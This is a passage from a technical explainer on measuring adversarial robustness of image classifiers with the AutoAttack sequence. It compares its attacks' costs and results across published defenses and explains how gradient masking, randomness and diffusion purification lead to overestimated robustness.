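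None of these runs attacked all 999 classes, so both rankings may have missed some vulnerable images. But if a better-founded choice of nine targets breaks at most three more images in 5,000, ranking by logit is unlikely to distort an ImageNet result much. The first few targets also account for most of the attack's success. In an earlier test by Gowal and colleagues on three ImageNet models at a radius of 16/255, MultiTargeted outperformed untargeted PGD with the same budget once it had two targets.

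Another approach is to choose the target during the attack. *Opportunistic Target Selection* (2026), which deals with black-box attacks, runs an untargeted attack for a few iterations, then targets the most probable wrong class at that point for the rest of the attack. Switching after 5 iterations worked as well as switching after 500, and waiting until the same class had led for several steps in a row brought no measurable benefit. Following only one target saves queries, but it does not prevent the failure in the one-dimensional example, where an attack that started on the wrong side would lock onto B.

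### Can one untargeted run replace nine targeted ones?

Nine runs take a lot of computation, and Al-Najjar and Jelasity tried to get the same result from one untargeted run. They presented their study at ESANN, a neural-networks conference, in April 2026. It compares APGD-T with several untargeted versions of APGD on 12 WideResNets, using 100 iterations per run and the same type of GPU throughout. They ran each untargeted attack once on the eight models already described and with five restarts on four more from RobustBench.

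The "hybrid" column below is their strongest untargeted version, the one with the extra opening steps.

| Model | Untargeted DLR | Hybrid | APGD-T | Time, hybrid | Time, APGD-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, larger network | 71.61% | 70.74% | 70.73% | 1,372 s | 9,897 s |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, larger network | 43.92% | 42.88% | 42.70% | 1,107 s | 6,343 s |
| SVHN, ℓ∞ | 66.21% | 64.72% | 64.02% | 742 s | 4,965 s |
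| TinyImageNet, ℓ∞ | 32.52% | 31.40% | 31.28% | 648 s | 3,294 s |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, smaller network | 83.86% | 83.65% | 83.63% | 288 s | 2,339 s |
| RobustBench, CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 66.85% | 65.89% | 65.82% | 6,340 s | 11,163 s |
| RobustBench, CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, smaller network | 33.42% | 32.24% | 32.09% | 749 s | 1,272 s |

APGD-T was the strongest single attack on all 12 models. Untargeted DLR left robust accuracy 0.23 to 2.19 points higher, and the hybrid left it less than 0.2 points higher on every model except the SVHN model.

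With one run each, the hybrid was five to eight times as fast as APGD-T. The factor is below nine because APGD-T drops the images it has broken before moving to the next target, and it is smallest where APGD-T breaks the largest share of images. On the RobustBench models, the hybrid took more than half as long as APGD-T. The times suggest that only the untargeted attacks had five restarts there, while APGD-T had one run per target. Even with the restarts, the hybrid broke fewer images than APGD-T.

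Al-Najjar and Jelasity also combined each untargeted attack with APGD-T and counted an image as broken if either succeeded. This lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.2 points compared with APGD-T alone, so on these models APGD-T breaks nearly every image that an untargeted attack breaks.

Their explanation for the hybrid's success is less convincing. They concluded that cross-entropy is the better loss to open with, because the reverse order, with DLR in the opening phase and cross-entropy in the main loop, was weaker than using DLR throughout. But the reverse order beat using cross-entropy throughout on all eight models on which they tested it, by 0.33 to 1.05 points. Opening with the other loss therefore helped both DLR and cross-entropy runs, so changing the loss may matter more than the order. In *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks*, PGD runs that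 switched between the two losses also gave lower robust accuracy than runs with either loss alone, by 1.39 points on average.

Al-Najjar and Jelasity suggest replacing untargeted DLR in AutoAttack with the hybrid. However, the standard sequence contains only the targeted version, and replacing that would make the evaluation faster but slightly weaker. The hybrid looks more useful for frequent checks while a model is in development. Even for that use, it needs to be tested on harder cases, because untargeted DLR was already within 2.2 points of APGD-T on all 12 models in the study. None of them used a defense like Kim and Wang's, where the gap was more than 12 points.

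## Running the full AutoAttack sequence and what it costs

Even on Kim and Wang's defense, where targeting helped most, APGD-T missed some adversarial examples, and the full AutoAttack sequence lowered robust accuracy from 35.93% to 34.22%. The sequence consists of four attacks in a fixed order, and an image that survives all of them takes about 9,700 queries:

| Attack | Settings | Queries per surviving image |
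|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | one run of 100 iterations | 200 |
| APGD-T | nine targets, 100 iterations each | 1,800 |
| FAB-T | nine targets, 100 iterations each | 2,700 |
| Square Attack | one run | 5,000 |

An APGD iteration takes one forward and one backward pass. FAB-T needs a second forward pass at each iteration, and Square Attack uses only forward passes.

In a copy of the code on Hugging Face, AutoAttack first sets aside the images that the model already misclassifies. Each attack then runs on the unmodified versions of the images that all earlier attacks failed to break. Since one success by any attack is enough, changing the order would change the amount of compute needed but not the result, apart from random variation. The standard order saves time because the first attack, which needs the least compute, removes most of the vulnerable images.

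The log shows robust accuracy after each attack, counting all the attacks run so far. If accuracy barely drops after Square Attack, that attack found few images that the others had missed, but it may still be strong on its own. To find out, the evaluator can use a separate function that runs each attack on the full test set.

### FAB-T and Square Attack

APGD looks for the highest loss within a fixed radius. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019) introduced the fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB), which instead looks for the smallest change that causes an error. At each iteration, FAB uses the logits and their gradients to approximate the nearby decision boundary by a flat surface. It projects both the current point and the original image onto this surface, then moves to a weighted average of the two projections, usually overshooting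 slightly. Including the original image's projection keeps the search from drifting unnecessarily far from that image. Whenever the model misclassifies the new point, FAB moves a tenth of the way back toward the original image and continues from there, finding progressively closer adversarial examples. Untargeted FAB compares the boundaries with all wrong classes at every iteration, which requires a gradient for each class and becomes impractical with ImageNet's 1,000 classes. FAB-T considers only the boundary between the correct class and one target class in each run.

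For the two-input classifier with score s = 3x₁ − 4x₂ + 0.4, the flat approximation of the boundary is exact. At the original input, s is 0.6, so the boundary is 0.6/7 = 0.086 away in ℓ∞ and 0.6/5 = 0.12 away in ℓ2. These distances agree with the PGD runs at radius 0.1, which succeeded in ℓ∞ and failed in ℓ2. FAB has no step size to choose. Multiplying the score by 1,000 stopped PGD completely but doesn't affect FAB, because the factor cancels in the division. FAB still needs meaningful gradients, and its untargeted version failed on every image when run against the discontinuous classifier by Xiao and colleagues.

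Square Attack, introduced by Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), uses random search instead of gradients. Its ℓ∞ version first adds vertical stripes one pixel wide that raise or lower each color by the full ε. It then repeatedly picks a random square in the image and, for each color channel, sets the change inside it to either +ε or −ε. It keeps the new image only if the correct logit's lead over the highest wrong logit has shrunk, and stops as soon as the model misclassifies the image. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose stripes and squares because convolutional networks are especially sensitive to them.

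The squares shrink on a fixed schedule. On a CIFAR-10 image, they start at 29 pixels on each side and reach 4 pixels after 4,000 queries. AutoAttack uses the schedule for a 10,000-query run but stops at 5,000, so it skips the last two reductions, which would bring the side to 2 pixels.

### How the standard sequence changed

The standard sequence in the first version of the AutoAttack paper had no targeted attacks. Croce and Hein ran APGD with cross-entropy, APGD with the DLR loss, and untargeted FAB, each with five random restarts, and then Square Attack. On 32 of 33 models, this gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported. The exception was the defense by Alayrac and colleagues, for which the MultiTargeted attack had given 56.30% and AutoAttack gave 56.92%. Croce and Hein then added APGD-T and FAB-T in a version called AutoAttack+, which needed more compute and lowered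 the model's robust accuracy to 56.01%.

In August 2020 they put the targeted attacks into the standard sequence in place of untargeted DLR and untargeted FAB. The project page, which Ecosyste.ms' *AutoAttack* reproduces, explains that the new sequence can handle datasets with many classes and is faster and more accurate. The following table compares the two standard sequences with AutoAttack+:

| Model | First standard sequence | Current standard sequence | AutoAttack+ |
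|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon, CIFAR-10 | 59.65% | 59.53% | 59.50% |
| Alayrac, CIFAR-10 | 56.92% | 56.03% | 56.01% |
| TRADES, CIFAR-10 | 53.18% | 53.08% | 53.04% |
| Mądry, CIFAR-10 | 44.29% | 44.04% | 44.01% |
| Zhang and Xu, CIFAR-10 | 38.57% | 36.45% | |
| Kim and Wang, CIFAR-10 | 36.10% | 34.22% | |
| TRADES, MNIST | 92.76% | 92.81% | 92.74% |
| Mądry, MNIST | 88.43% | 88.50% | 88.43% |

The change made little difference on ordinary adversarially trained models but shifted results by about two points on the defenses with imbalanced gradients. On MNIST, the first sequence was slightly stronger. Two AutoAttack results can therefore differ by about two points if only one of them predates August 2020.

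The code still includes AutoAttack+ as the "plus" version, which runs all six attacks. It takes at least 13,000 queries per surviving image, a third more than "standard", and breaks only two to seven more images out of 10,000 on the models in the table, which is rarely worth the extra compute. A third version, "rand", is for models whose output varies between runs. It runs untargeted APGD twice, once with cross-entropy and once with DLR, and averages 20 gradients at every step.

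### The evaluation of 49 models

Croce and Hein used the revised standard sequence to test 49 deterministic models from recent papers. In all but one case, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported. The difference exceeded 10 points for 13 models and 30 points for 8. These are some of the results:

| Defense | Published | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Xu, CIFAR-10 | 68.7% | 36.45% |
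| Carmon, CIFAR-10 | 62.5% | 59.53% |
| Alayrac, CIFAR-10 | 56.30% | 56.03% |
| Qin, CIFAR-10 | 52.81% | 52.84% |
| Mądry, CIFAR-10 | 47.04% | 44.04% |
| Mustafa, CIFAR-10 | 32.32% | 0.28% |
| Pang, CIFAR-10 | 31.4% | 0.00% |
| Taghanaki, MNIST | 64.25% | 0.00% |

Zhang and Xu's defense was six percentage points better than Carmon's by the published figures, but under AutoAttack it is 23 points worse, and also worse than Mądry and colleagues' much older model. Smaller differences matter less, because some of the original papers used only part of the test set or a slightly different network. The one exception, by Qin and colleagues, is a difference of three images out of 10,000.

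The Pang model is the best argument for running several attacks. It kept 89.48% accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy, and an evaluator who ran only that attack would have called it the most robust CIFAR-10 model. In the earlier test with the first standard sequence, Square Attack reduced its accuracy to 35.83%, APGD with the untargeted DLR loss to 0.49%, and FAB to 0.03%.

Each attack in that earlier test failed this way at least once. On a defense by Chan and colleagues, Square Attack left 71.76% accuracy, while APGD with the untargeted DLR loss left 1.20%. None of the four attacks would have corrected the published record by itself. Of the 33 models, APGD with cross-entropy gave a lower accuracy than originally reported for 22, APGD with untargeted DLR for 28, FAB for 29 and Square Attack for 13. Even when all four attacks work, they succeed on partly different images. On Carmon's model,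 the best single attack left 60.62% accuracy and the four together left 59.65%.

Public challenges for the Mądry and TRADES models offer a separate check, because other researchers had attacked both with large budgets. On CIFAR-10, the best listed attacks reduced the models' accuracy to 44.03% and 53.07%, and AutoAttack came within 0.01 points of both results without any tuning. On the MNIST model by Mądry and colleagues, it fell a quarter of a point short of the record. For models trained in the ordinary way, then, the standard sequence was about as strong as any attack available in 2020.

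### What each attack adds

Most of the computation goes to attacks that usually find nothing new. Melis, Scionis and colleagues ran the sequence on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images in *Less is More?* (2025) and recorded its progress after each attack. The table gives their ℓ∞ results for two models: a WideResNet-28-10 with strong adversarial training, and a ResNet-18 with the defense by Xiao and colleagues, which masks gradients.

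| After | WideResNet: success | Queries per image | Total time | Masked model: success | Queries per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | 28.6% | 196 | 74 s | 64.3% | 142 |
| APGD-T | 32.2% | 1,440 | 556 s | 75.6% | 629 |
| FAB-T | 32.2% | 3,290 | 1,258 s | 75.6% | 1,267 |
| Square Attack | 32.2% | 6,683 | 2,449 s | 86.5% | 1,818 |

On the WideResNet, FAB-T and Square Attack used 78% of the queries and broke no additional images. On the masked model, FAB-T again broke no additional images, but Square Attack broke 109. These runs started from the unmodified images. With random starting points, as in the standard version, the attack success rates on the WideResNet were the same, and Square Attack raised the rate on the masked model from 76.7% to 86.3%.

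We can predict most of the query count from the share of images that survive every attack. On the WideResNet this share was 67.8%. Multiplying it by Square Attack's limit of 5,000 queries gives 3,390 queries per image, almost exactly the 3,393 that Square Attack added. Surviving images account for about 98% of all the queries in this run. A more robust model therefore takes more queries to evaluate, and almost all the extra queries go to images that no attack breaks.

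Melis and colleagues also tested two other adversarially trained models in ℓ∞, and all three again in ℓ2. FAB-T and Square Attack each fooled the model on at most one more image per 1,000. The sample is too small to show that these attacks are useless, because an attack that finds nothing in 1,000 images could still lower robust accuracy on the full test set by up to about 0.3 points, which is more than the gap between many competing defenses.

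FAB-T adds little to the sequence because it runs after APGD-T. When Croce and Hein ran the two attacks separately on five CIFAR-10 models, FAB-T was only 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points weaker. In the first standard sequence, before APGD had a targeted version, FAB was the best single attack on most CIFAR-10 models. On Zhang and Xu's model, for example, FAB reduced accuracy to 40.60%, while untargeted APGD with the DLR loss reduced it to 49.43%. APGD-T later reduced it to 37.54%.

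Melis and colleagues recommend running only the two APGD attacks on standard robust models, and the full sequence if gradient masking is a possibility. We can check this advice on more models by comparing Croce and Hein's results for APGD-T alone with the full sequence:

| Model | APGD-T alone | Full sequence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, CIFAR-10 | 53.10% | 53.08% | 0.02 |
| Mądry, CIFAR-10 | 44.28% | 44.04% | 0.24 |
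| Ding (MMA), CIFAR-10 | 41.74% | 41.44% | 0.30 |
| Zhang and Xu, CIFAR-10 | 37.54% | 36.45% | 1.09 |
| Kim and Wang, CIFAR-10 | 35.93% | 34.22% | 1.71 |
| Xiao, CIFAR-10 | 32.34% | 18.50% | 13.84 |
| Mądry, MNIST | 90.57% | 88.50% | 2.07 |
| Jang, MNIST | 93.56% | 87.99% | 5.57 |

The advice holds for the first three models but fails on MNIST, where the evaluation relies mainly on Square Attack even for Mądry and colleagues' ordinary adversarially trained model. It is also hard to follow for a new defense, because the evaluator doesn't yet know whether the defense masks gradients, and Square Attack is one of the main ways to find out.

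The study also found that averaging gradients over repeated evaluations hardly changed the results. This is weak evidence about randomized models, because turning on averaging raised the number of queries in the first attack on the WideResNet from 196 per image to 197, whereas averaging 20 gradients per step, as "rand" does, would have multiplied it.

### What an evaluator can leave out

The two APGD attacks are enough while a CIFAR model is in development. They use about a fifth of the full sequence's queries, and any error in their robustness estimate is likely to be similar across training runs. For a published result, FAB-T is the safest attack to drop. Square Attack should be kept, but it doesn't have to run on every image.

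Suppose 6,780 of 10,000 images survive APGD-T. Running Square Attack on all of them would take up to 34 million queries, while a random sample of 300 would take at most 1.5 million. If all 300 survive, we can be about 95% confident that Square Attack would break fewer than 1% of the 6,780, lowering robust accuracy by less than 0.7 points. On the masked model above, Square Attack broke 45% of the images that APGD-T had left, so even a sample of 20 would almost certainly have exposed the problem.

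Some researchers shorten the sequence. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) evaluates a new type of classifier on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 without FAB, with 40 steps instead of 100, and on a fixed quarter of the test images. Wang reports robust accuracies about 0.5 points higher than the same models' scores on RobustBench, and attributes the difference to images on which the attack fails in 40 steps but would succeed in 100.

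Leaving out an attack or shortening it should make a model look more robust, if it changes the result at all, while testing fewer images can move the result in either direction. For a model with a robust accuracy of 70%, a random quarter of the CIFAR-10 test set (2,500 images) gives a figure within about 1.6 points of the full result 95% of the time. That margin is three times the offset that Wang reports, so a score from 2,500 images is too imprecise to rank a model against others with similar scores on all 10,000.

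Reducing APGD from 100 steps to 40 is a fairly mild cut. The checkpoints then fall at iterations 8, 15, 21, 26, 30, 33, 35, 37 and 39, which keeps the long first phase and the gradual shortening of later ones. The 10-step default in Torchattacks does not keep this pattern. With nine targets, the cut reduces the two APGD attacks from 2,000 queries per surviving image to 800, but Square Attack still takes 5,000 at its standard setting, so the proportional saving across the full sequence is smaller.

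Wang lists the second attack as APGD-DLR, which could mean either the untargeted attack or APGD-T. The difference matters more than dropping FAB does, since untargeted DLR was typically 2.5 points weaker than APGD-T. Wang re-evaluated the existing models under the same shortened protocol, which is much better than comparing new results with leaderboard scores. But the comparison is sure to be fair only if the cuts weaken the attack equally on every model, which is doubtful when one model masks its gradients. Wang's classifier masks its gradients, which is a good reason to have kept Square Attack and added attacks on substitute models.

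Researchers who shorten the sequence should state which attacks they ran, with which losses and how many targets, iterations and restarts. They should also state how many test images they used and how they chose them. "Evaluated with AutoAttack" is accurate only for the complete standard sequence at its default settings. If they compare their result with older models, they should report those models' scores under both the shortened and full sequences, so that readers can see how much the shortening changed the scores.

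### Giving up on hard images

Another way to save time is to abandon images that are hard to attack successfully. Ye Liu and colleagues (2022) did this in Adaptive Auto Attack, or A³, which identifies those images from statistics gathered during the attack. According to the abstract on Wizwand, they tested it on nearly 50 defenses and got a lower robust accuracy than existing methods in every case, with a tenth of the iterations on average. They also beat 1,680 other teams with A³ to win a 2021 competition for white-box attacks.

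A tenfold saving is plausible, since surviving images took about 98% of the queries in the WideResNet run. Abandoning an image can't make the model look less robust than it is, but it can make the model look more robust if the image seemed hard only because the gradients were misleading. On the masked model, Square Attack broke nearly half the images that had withstood APGD-T, and a rule that judges difficulty by a gradient attack's progress could have discarded those images first. A³ is therefore a good choice for a fast and strong white-box test, but a new defense still needs a gradient-free attack on at least some of the images that A³ abandoned.

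## When Auto-PGD overestimates robustness and how to tell

APGD follows the model's gradient, so it overestimates robustness when that gradient poorly predicts the loss a short distance away. It also overestimates robustness when the model's output for the same input changes from one query to the next. The best-known case of a misleading gradient is the masked model by Xiao and colleagues.

### Discontinuous models

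That model replaces ReLU with an activation called k-winners-take-all (k-WTA), which keeps the k largest values in a layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the input can change which values are the k largest, which makes the output jump. In *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, Xiao, Zhong and Zheng designed the activation to do this so that the gradient would be invalid at points spread densely through the input space.

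When a layer keeps only its largest unit, the gradient can lead an attack in the wrong direction. Suppose a layer has two units with values u = 1.00 + 2x and v = 1.01 + x, where x is the change to one input value. The correct class's score is u if u is larger and 2v if v is larger. At x = 0, v is larger, so the score is 2.02 with a slope of +2. An attack that follows the gradient to lower the score therefore decreases x, and at x = −0.02 the score is 1.98. Increasing x by the same amount would have made u larger and cut the score to 1.04. A better step size does not help, because the attack is moving away from the drop.

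The figures for Xiao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model depend heavily on the attack:

| Evaluation | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| FAB-T | 79.28% (the same as clean accuracy) |
| Xiao and colleagues' own evaluation | 52.4% |
| APGD with cross-entropy | 39.99% |
| APGD-T | 32.34% |
| Square Attack, one run | 20.44% |
| Full AutoAttack sequence | 18.50% |
| Square Attack, 30 restarts | 7.40% |

Croce and colleagues ran the last of these as a simple adaptive attack. In a smaller test on 500 images, Croce and Hein got a similar 8.0% with 10 restarts of 10,000 queries each. AutoAttack had correctly shown that the published figure was much too high, but its figure was still more than twice the lower one.

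If a gradient-free attack beats the gradient-based ones, Auto-PGD is probably overestimating robustness, because a white-box attacker should do at least as well as a black-box one. The easiest remedy is to run Square Attack with more restarts. A stronger remedy is to estimate the gradient from the loss at many random nearby points, which smooths over jumps in the loss. Tramèr and colleagues used this approach against k-WTA and reduced its accuracy to nearly zero.

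### Smooth models with misleading gradients

A model can have masked gradients without any discontinuity. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, put a small denoising network in front of an ordinary classifier. The denoiser is fully differentiable and has a skip connection, a shortcut that normally helps gradients pass through. They froze the classifier and trained the denoiser adversarially at a learning rate of about 10⁻⁶ for at most one epoch, whereas ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10 takes dozens.

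The combined models kept the classifier's clean accuracy, and PGD with 50 steps and five restarts lowered it by only a few points. APGD and FAB-T also performed poorly. The recipe worked in every case, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet and on several kinds of network. But an attack based on backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) succeeded on nearly every image, so the models had almost no real robustness. BPDA runs the real model forward, then computes the gradient with a simpler function in place of the part that interferes with it.

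An implausibly good result is the first clue that Auto-PGD has overestimated a model's robustness. When Croce and colleagues surveyed the models on their leaderboard in 2021, every one with high ℓ∞ robustness on CIFAR-10 had noticeably lower clean accuracy than an ordinary model. A high robustness score is suspect if the defense took only one epoch of training and didn't reduce clean accuracy.

Gradient-free attacks are the second way to detect overestimated robustness. Square Attack was partly effective on these models, and so was zero-order PGD, which estimates the gradient by raising and lowering the values of a block of pixels and comparing the losses. But Boytsov and colleagues found that both attacks are easy to defeat by training three such models and picking one at random for each prediction.

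### Randomized models

If a model's output varies between runs, so does its gradient, and a single gradient may be a poor guide to the model's average behavior. AutoAttack's "rand" version therefore averages 20 gradients at every step, a technique called expectation over transformation (EoT). Averaging 20 independent gradients reduces the random part by a factor of about 4.5, the square root of 20. Each 100-iteration run then takes 4,000 queries, so the two APGD runs in "rand" take 8,000, not far below the 9,700 of the standard sequence.

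In 2020 Croce and Hein tested nine combinations of randomized defense and radius on CIFAR-10. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than published in all nine, by more than 10 points in seven. These are the results at radius 8/255:

| Defense | Published | APGD with cross-entropy | APGD with DLR | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang (ensemble) | 51.48% | 48.81% | 49.37% | 45.56% |
| Yang, adversarially trained | 52.8% | 30.1% | 31.9% | 26.3% |
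| Yang, ordinary training | 40.8% | 21.5% | 24.3% | 18.2% |
| Grathwohl, JEM-10 | 47.6% | 11.69% | 15.88% | 9.92% |
| Grathwohl, JEM-1 | 41.8% | 9.15% | 13.85% | 8.15% |
| Grathwohl, JEM-0 | 19.8% | 7.19% | 12.63% | 6.36% |

Only the first three rows test gradient averaging, so the evidence that it works comes from three models, two of them tested on 1,000 images. Randomness had little influence on Grathwohl and colleagues' models, so Croce and Hein attacked JEM-0 as if it were deterministic and reused the resulting images on the other two.

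The other attacks in the standard sequence are poor backups for this kind of model. FAB returns points very close to the decision boundary, where a slight variation in the model undoes the misclassification. Square Attack has difficulty distinguishing changes that lower the margin from random variation in the model's output. Croce and Hein averaged over 20 forward passes and cut the attack to 1,000 iterations to save time, but it still left Wang's model with 78.61% accuracy. The released "rand" version includes neither attack.

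That leaves a gap for a model that is both random and gradient-masked. In Boytsov and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, a random ensemble of three masked models with an adversarially trained classifier behind them kept 90.8% accuracy under AutoAttack and 18.2% under an adaptive attack. Averaging 20 gradients dealt with the randomness, but the average was still misleading because the individual gradients were masked.

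To check for this, the evaluator can fix the random choice and attack each member of the ensemble separately with the full deterministic sequence, including Square Attack. If these attacks succeed, much of the ensemble's score comes from the randomness. The randomness can also be accidental. PyTorch models have a training mode in which some networks switch off random units, and a model left in this mode behaves like a randomized ensemble. Switching it to evaluation mode is enough to fix this.

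Even with a perfect attack, the robust accuracy of a randomized model is ambiguous because it depends on how many times the attacker can submit each image. Suppose the model misclassifies a certain altered image 30% of the time. Its average accuracy on that image is 70%, but an attacker who can submit the image ten times has a 97% chance of getting at least one error. An evaluation should state whether it measures accuracy on a single try or over repeated tries.

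### Purification at test time

Purification defenses try to remove the adversarial change from an image before classifying it. The best-known kind uses a diffusion model, a network trained to remove random noise from images step by step. DiffPure, for example, adds a moderate amount of noise meant to mask the adversarial change, then removes the noise with the diffusion model. An ordinary classifier labels the result.

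To attack the whole system, APGD needs the gradient of the final loss with respect to the original input, and computing it requires backpropagating through every denoising step. Each step runs a large network in full, so storing the intermediate values takes a lot of memory. The gradient can also shrink or grow out of control over so many steps, and the fresh noise at each step makes it random. *DiffAttack* (2023) attributes AutoAttack's failures on purifiers to these three difficulties.

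Some evaluators avoided computing the exact gradient through a diffusion purifier by approximating it or leaving the diffusion process out of the backward pass. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) computed it exactly in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, saving memory by storing only some of the intermediate values and recalculating the others when needed. Under 20 steps of PGD with ten gradients averaged per step, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 55.96% for DiffPure, compared with a published 70.64%, and 40.97% for GDMP, another diffusion purifier, compared with a published 90.10%. Averaging accounted for much of the difference, as the same attack with one gradient per step left DiffPure at 69.04%.

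Liu and colleagues also found that AutoAttack's "rand" version sometimes gave purifiers a higher robust accuracy than the standard version did, even though "rand" is meant for random models. They traced the problem to how AutoAttack chooses the image it returns. After each attack, it classifies the altered image once and treats the image as broken if the answer is wrong.

One check is enough for a deterministic model, but not for a randomized one. Suppose the first attack finds an altered image that a randomized model misclassifies 30% of the time, and the model happens to misclassify it during the check. AutoAttack keeps this image and doesn't run the second attack on it, although that attack might have found one that the model misclassifies 90% of the time. When the evaluator then measures accuracy on the returned images, the model will probably classify this one correctly. AutoAttack can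 also return an image without attacking it at all, if the model happens to misclassify the unmodified image before the first attack begins.

Their correction classifies each candidate 20 times and keeps the one with the lowest accuracy. They released it as *AutoAttackFix* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for DiffPure and two similar purifiers:

| Purifier and norm | AutoAttack "rand" | Corrected | PGD, ten gradients averaged |
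|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, ℓ∞ | 62.11% | 56.25% | 55.96% |
| DDPM, ℓ∞ | 57.81% | 46.88% | 48.63% |
| DDIM, ℓ∞ | 50.20% | 40.62% | 44.73% |
| DiffPure, ℓ2 | 81.84% | 76.37% | 75.78% |
| DDPM, ℓ2 | 71.68% | 71.09% | 72.27% |
| DDIM, ℓ2 | 77.15% | 70.70% | 71.68% |

The correction lowered the result by 5 to 11 points in five of the six cases. In four of them, the corrected AutoAttack was also stronger than PGD by up to 4 points. But it took nearly 25 hours on one model, five times as long as PGD, and Liu and colleagues used PGD for the rest of their study.

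The correction may not go far enough, because all the faulty lines it lists are in the file that combines the attacks. APGD's own code still returns the latest point that the model misclassified, even if the model misclassified it only once. A model that errs at random 5% of the time has a 99% chance of making at least one such error in 100 iterations, so on a randomized model APGD may return a point that was misclassified by chance instead of the strongest point of the run. An evaluator can get around this by having APGD also return the highest-loss point and classifying both points many times.

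How robust purifiers really are depends on what the attacker knows. Liu and colleagues repeated the ℓ∞ attack on the DDPM purifier, giving the attacker the exact random numbers that the model would use:

| Random numbers known to the attacker | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 47.27% |
| Those used to add noise | 45.41% |
| Those used while removing it | 35.25% |
| Both | 16.80% |

Most of the apparent robustness therefore comes from the attacker not knowing the random numbers, and the purifier removes adversarial changes rather poorly. A real attacker would rarely know these numbers, so 47% is valid for a threat model that keeps them secret. The 17% figure is the one to compare with a deterministic defense.

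The choice of attack can reverse the ranking of defenses. In *Adversarial Guided Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2024), purifiers did better than adversarially trained models under AutoAttack but worse under PGD with averaged gradients. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) had already proposed a separate test procedure for such defenses, built around PGD with averaged gradients. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) also reports that earlier work overestimated the robustness gains from diffusion-based purification. A fair comparison uses each model's lower robust accuracy under the two attacks.

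### Optimization at test time

Other defenses run an optimization loop for every input, for example by adjusting the image until it scores well on an auxiliary measure. To attack them, APGD has to differentiate through a process that itself computes gradients, which takes a great deal of computation and is sometimes impossible. According to Croce and colleagues, such defenses usually need attacks with losses designed by hand for each case.

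A first test that takes little compute is to remove the loop, attack the remaining classifier with the standard sequence, and feed the altered images to the complete defense. If the complete defense misclassifies many of them, it isn't robust. If it classifies most of them correctly, that is only weak evidence of robustness, because the attack ignored the loop. A stronger test runs the loop in the forward pass and skips it in the backward pass, as BPDA does.

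### What AutoAttack's warnings catch

Since September 2021, AutoAttack has checked automatically for several of these situations:

| Warning | What triggers it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Square Attack improves the result | Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks | Masked models on which Square Attack also fails |
| Randomized model | Repeated passes on the same images give different outputs | Whether averaging gradients is enough |
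| Zero gradients | The gradient is exactly zero for some images | Nonzero gradients that point the wrong way, as with k-WTA |
| Optimization at test time | The model computes gradients while making a prediction | Purifiers that only run a network forward |
| Probabilities in place of logits | The outputs are nonnegative and add up to 1 | Logits with an extreme scale |
| Too few classes | The model has too few classes for the DLR losses | Any weakness of the model itself |

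The first warning is the most informative because it depends on how the attacks performed, not on how the model is built. Croce and colleagues added it after Square Attack lowered the accuracy of Xiao and colleagues' model by more than 10 points. That model was the only entry they had flagged when they published the leaderboard's description.

The threshold of 0.2 points is 20 images out of 10,000 but only two out of 1,000, so in a sample of 1,000, three images are enough to trigger the warning. The warning can also appear for a sound defense, especially on MNIST, where the sequence relies mainly on Square Attack. It means that the gradient-based attacks missed some adversarial examples, but there may be few or many. Evaluators who skip Square Attack to save time will not get the warning.

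None of the other checks measures robustness, and a model that triggers none of them may still mask its gradients. The warnings are also easy to overlook, because AutoAttack prints a line of text and continues with the attack. Boytsov and colleagues call the message "easy-to-miss", and had themselves run the standard version on a randomized model without realizing that it could fail there. Anyone who runs AutoAttack inside a larger script should search its log for warnings before recording the score.

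### Indicators from the attack itself

Six indicators published in 2022 can help detect problems in an attack from the record of its run, so they work with APGD and other gradient-based attacks.

Two of the warning signs concern the model's responses. The first is a gradient that is zero or undefined. The second is instability, which the evaluator tests for by adding tiny random changes to the input and checking whether the loss swings widely. This test catches a problem that AutoAttack's own checks miss in k-WTA models, which have nonzero gradients but a loss that jumps from one point to the next.

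Two more causes of overestimated robustness concern the search. A silent success occurs when the attack passes through an adversarial example but returns a different point. APGD's released code avoids this on deterministic models. Incomplete optimization means that the loss is still rising when the run ends, so more iterations would probably help. This is slightly harder to judge with APGD, because its loss often rises late in the run, when the steps become small. A separate run with more iterations is a more reliable check than the slope of the loss over the last few iterations. If 1,000 iterations break noticeably more images than 100, the 100-iteration result overestimated robustness.

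The fifth indicator applies when the attack uses a substitute for the real model, as BPDA does. If the altered images fool the substitute but not the real model, the substitute is a poor approximation, and the attack's failure is not evidence of robustness. With a purifier, this happens when skipping the denoising steps gives an attack direction that doesn't work on the real system.

For the last indicator, the evaluator removes the limit on the size of the change. An attack that may turn any image into any other should always succeed, so one that still fails has a problem with its gradients or its code. With APGD, the evaluator can check this in a few minutes by raising the radius and plotting robust accuracy against it. The curve should fall steadily to zero. If it levels off at 30%, the attack is not working on that 30% of the images.

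All six can reveal a failed attack, but they can't confirm that an attack worked. An attack might climb smoothly to a local maximum of the loss while an adversarial example exists elsewhere in the allowed set. Untargeted runs on models with imbalanced gradients do roughly this, and their loss curves show no sign of the problem.

### Is a fixed test enough?

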